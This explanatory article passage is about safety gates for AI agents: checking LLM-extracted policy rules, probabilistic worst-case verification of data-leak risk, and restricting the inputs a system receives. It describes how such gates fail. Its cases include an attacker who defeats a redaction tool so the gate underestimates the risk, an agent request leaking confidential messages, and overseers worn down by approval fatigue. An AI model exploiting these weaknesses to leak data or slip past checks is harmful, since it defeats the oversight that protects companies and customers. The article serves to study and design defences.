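An airline's staff can answer a question about a concrete case much more easily than they can check a page of logic. Asking them "The flight operated, but we denied this passenger boarding. Do we owe a refund?" would have exposed the mistake in the formal version of Ryanair's policy. The AWS system's solver generates test cases of this kind from the rules for reviewers to check. The system also uses fixed templates to put the rules into stiff English, so that no language model can introduce a new error.

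People spent hours correcting the Ryanair rules, which reduced wrong approvals from two to none in a test of 62 statements and raised recall from 25.0% to 45.5%. However, only 18 of the statements should have been rejected, so a system that wrongly approves 15% of such statements would still have about a 5% chance of approving none of them. The reviewers had also used about two-thirds of the tests while making their corrections. Bayless and colleagues also had their system translate 274 pages, which produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, and they acknowledge that policies of this size are hard for people to check.

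An automatic check can reduce how much a person has to review by flagging suspect sentences. In the access-rule study, a reviewer would have had to read 75 of the 714 sentences, of which 26 contained errors, 24 had minor problems and 25 were correct. Fixing every flagged error would have reduced the share of faulty sentences from 4.3% to 0.7%. When the judge caught an inserted error that made a rule cover too much, its one-line reason included both the wrong resource and the right one 81% of the time, which helps the reviewer find the error.

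At the same proportions, a check would flag 10.5% of the imaginary airline's 10,000 daily messages. If a clerk needs two minutes for each, reviewing them would take 35 hours of work a day. If the airline cares mainly about false permits, it can have clerks check only approved refunds. Reading all 400 of a day's refunds would take about 13 hours, and clerks would see all 20 wrong ones. Reading only the flagged refunds would take about an hour and a half, but about three wrong refunds a day would get through if the check missed errors as often as it did on the access rules. Customers whom the gate wrongly refused would still have to complain.

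These calculations assume that clerks notice errors. The evidence from machine translation is mixed. According to *INVAR-Agri*, back-translation made 52 users more confident without improving their translations, and users in a pilot study trusted fluent wrong output more than clumsy output. But in a study with physicians, back-translation exposed a critical error in medication instructions more often than an automatic quality estimate did. Amrollahi and colleagues say that even rules that pass their check should not be used in safety-critical systems unless a qualified expert in formal methods has independently reviewed them.

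### Two messages that each look safe

All these methods produce a yes or no, which the gate then treats as certain. A gate could instead keep the extractor's uncertainty and use it to calculate how likely an action is to break a rule. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) extends FORGE, the gate with Datalog rules, to do this.

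In their example, an agent is about to send a request to an outside service. The rule forbids this if the request draws on any message that refers to the company XYZ Corp. The request draws on two messages, one with unreleased revenue figures and one asking for a press release. Neither names the company, but a classifier estimates a 0.45 probability that the first refers to it and a 0.25 probability that the second does.

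A gate that turns each probability into a fact at a threshold of 0.5 records that neither message refers to XYZ Corp. It sees no risk and sends the request. If the two events are independent, the chance that at least one message refers to the company is

1 − (1 − 0.45)(1 − 0.25) = 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59

Independence is only an assumption, though. The risk is highest if the two events never occur together, because then no probability overlaps:

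0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70

It is lowest, at 0.45, if the second message refers to the company only when the first does. A gate that blocks anything above 0.5 would stop the request under either calculation, but one with a limit of 0.6 would stop it only under the worst-case calculation.

Assuming independence is especially misleading when an agent uses the same tool twice. A redaction tool that misses 10% of secrets will probably miss the same ones on a second pass, so the risk remains 10%, not the 1% that independence would imply. ProbLog, a language for rules with probabilities, treats its basic facts as independent. *PL-Guard* (2026), a system that checks chatbots' answers, translates written policies into ProbLog, so its estimates may have the same problem.

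For longer chains of events, the method looks for the highest risk that any combination of correlations could produce. An exact search has to consider 2ⁿ situations for n facts, so the researchers solve an easier problem whose answer is provably never lower than the true maximum. Solving it took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average for two sets of agent tasks. At risk limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the method blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was above the limit. On the tasks with shell commands, a simulation that assumed independence blocked only 60% to 70% of those actions. The researchers generated the probabilities in both sets at random and excluded the more complex tasks, so the results show that the calculation is accurate but don't measure how many real leaks it would prevent.

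Worst-case reasoning becomes less useful as an agent's history grows. If a request draws on 20 messages that each have a 5% chance of containing a secret, the worst-case probability that at least one does is 20 × 0.05 = 1, compared with 0.64 if the messages are independent. The gate would then have to block the request or ask a person. Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that frequent questions lead to approval fatigue, in which people start to approve requests without reading them.

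The guarantee also assumes that an attacker cannot influence how often the tools fail. In another of the paper's examples, an agent redacts a file that has a 90% chance of being sensitive, merges it with a file that has a 20% chance, and sends the result to an outsider. The redaction tool failed in 10% of past cases, so the worst-case risk is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. If an attacker gets the secrets into a format that the tool always misses, the true risk is at least 0.90, but the gate still calculates 0.30. Considering every possible correlation does not help, because the 10% failure rate is itself wrong.

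The researchers suggest two justifications for the assumption and leave testing them to others. Either the tool reads only material that no attacker can influence, or it can withstand an attacker's changes. The refund extractor reads the customer's own message, so the first justification does not apply. The second would require something like a certified extractor, but existing certificates cover only tiny changes to images. Without the assumption, the method still combines probabilities correctly, but its result is not a limit on the risk from a dishonest customer.

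### Fewer kinds of input

If nobody can establish how an extractor behaves on arbitrary input, designers can restrict what it receives. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend this for vehicles and other machines because "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". A drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace can rely on an ordinary navigation system to enforce the limit, with no AI in the check. An automatic shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not have to recognise cyclists, but it can go only where there is a track.

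A less drastic option is to approve a system only for certain conditions, such as motorways or slow traffic, and to give each set of conditions its own simple safety device. Radar and emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while cameras and speed control suit a motorway. Something then has to recognise which conditions apply, and a mistake selects the wrong device. Simple devices also react crudely, and a car that brakes hard for every cardboard box endangers the driver behind.

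Different kinds of sensors can compensate for each other's failures, but it is hard to establish how much. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation simplistic, because some scenes are hard for every sensor and no feasible amount of testing could confirm independence. Combining the sensors' readings can also introduce faults. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar. It detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its classification of her kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, so the software never correctly predicted her path.

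For the airline, the equivalent of a fenced track is a form on which a customer enters a booking number and selects "the airline cancelled my flight". The gate then checks the claim against the flight records. This removes the language model from the decision, but staff will have to handle some problems that the form does not cover. Restricting the extractor's output to a template achieves much less. When Habib and colleagues did this with their model, the share of usable outputs rose from 95.5% to 100%, but the share that exactly matched the reference rules rose only from 44.1% to 44.5%.

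A gate can also reject anything it cannot translate with confidence, as the AWS system does. This makes it less useful, but revising the rejected answers can recover some of the loss. On policies from six businesses, a language model revised its rejected answers using the system's explanations, and the share of approved answers rose from 10.8% to 43.9% after three rounds. Many of the original answers had left out a condition, which the model could add.

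Each new attempt is also another chance for a wrong answer to get through. In a related experiment with up to ten revisions, Bayless and colleagues used two other methods to judge the final answers. These put the system's soundness at 89.9% and 93.9%, well short of 99%, though those methods also make mistakes. The airline could reduce this risk by allowing only one revision and then passing the case to a clerk.
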